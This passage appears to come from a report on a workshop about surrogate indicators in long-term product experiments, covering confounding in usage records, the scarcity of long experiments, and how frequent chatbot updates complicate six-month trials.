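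Among the platforms at the workshop, complicated indicators often did no better than the simplest one, the early value of the outcome itself. Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants trusted indicators learned from experiments more than those learned from records of ordinary use. In such records, people who use an app heavily in their first week may stay longer simply because they have more free time. But learning indicators from experiments requires many long experiments, which few companies have, and the workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Even that has a weakness when the product keeps changing. If a developer updates its chatbot every month, people in a six-month trial finish with a version several updates newer than the one they started with.
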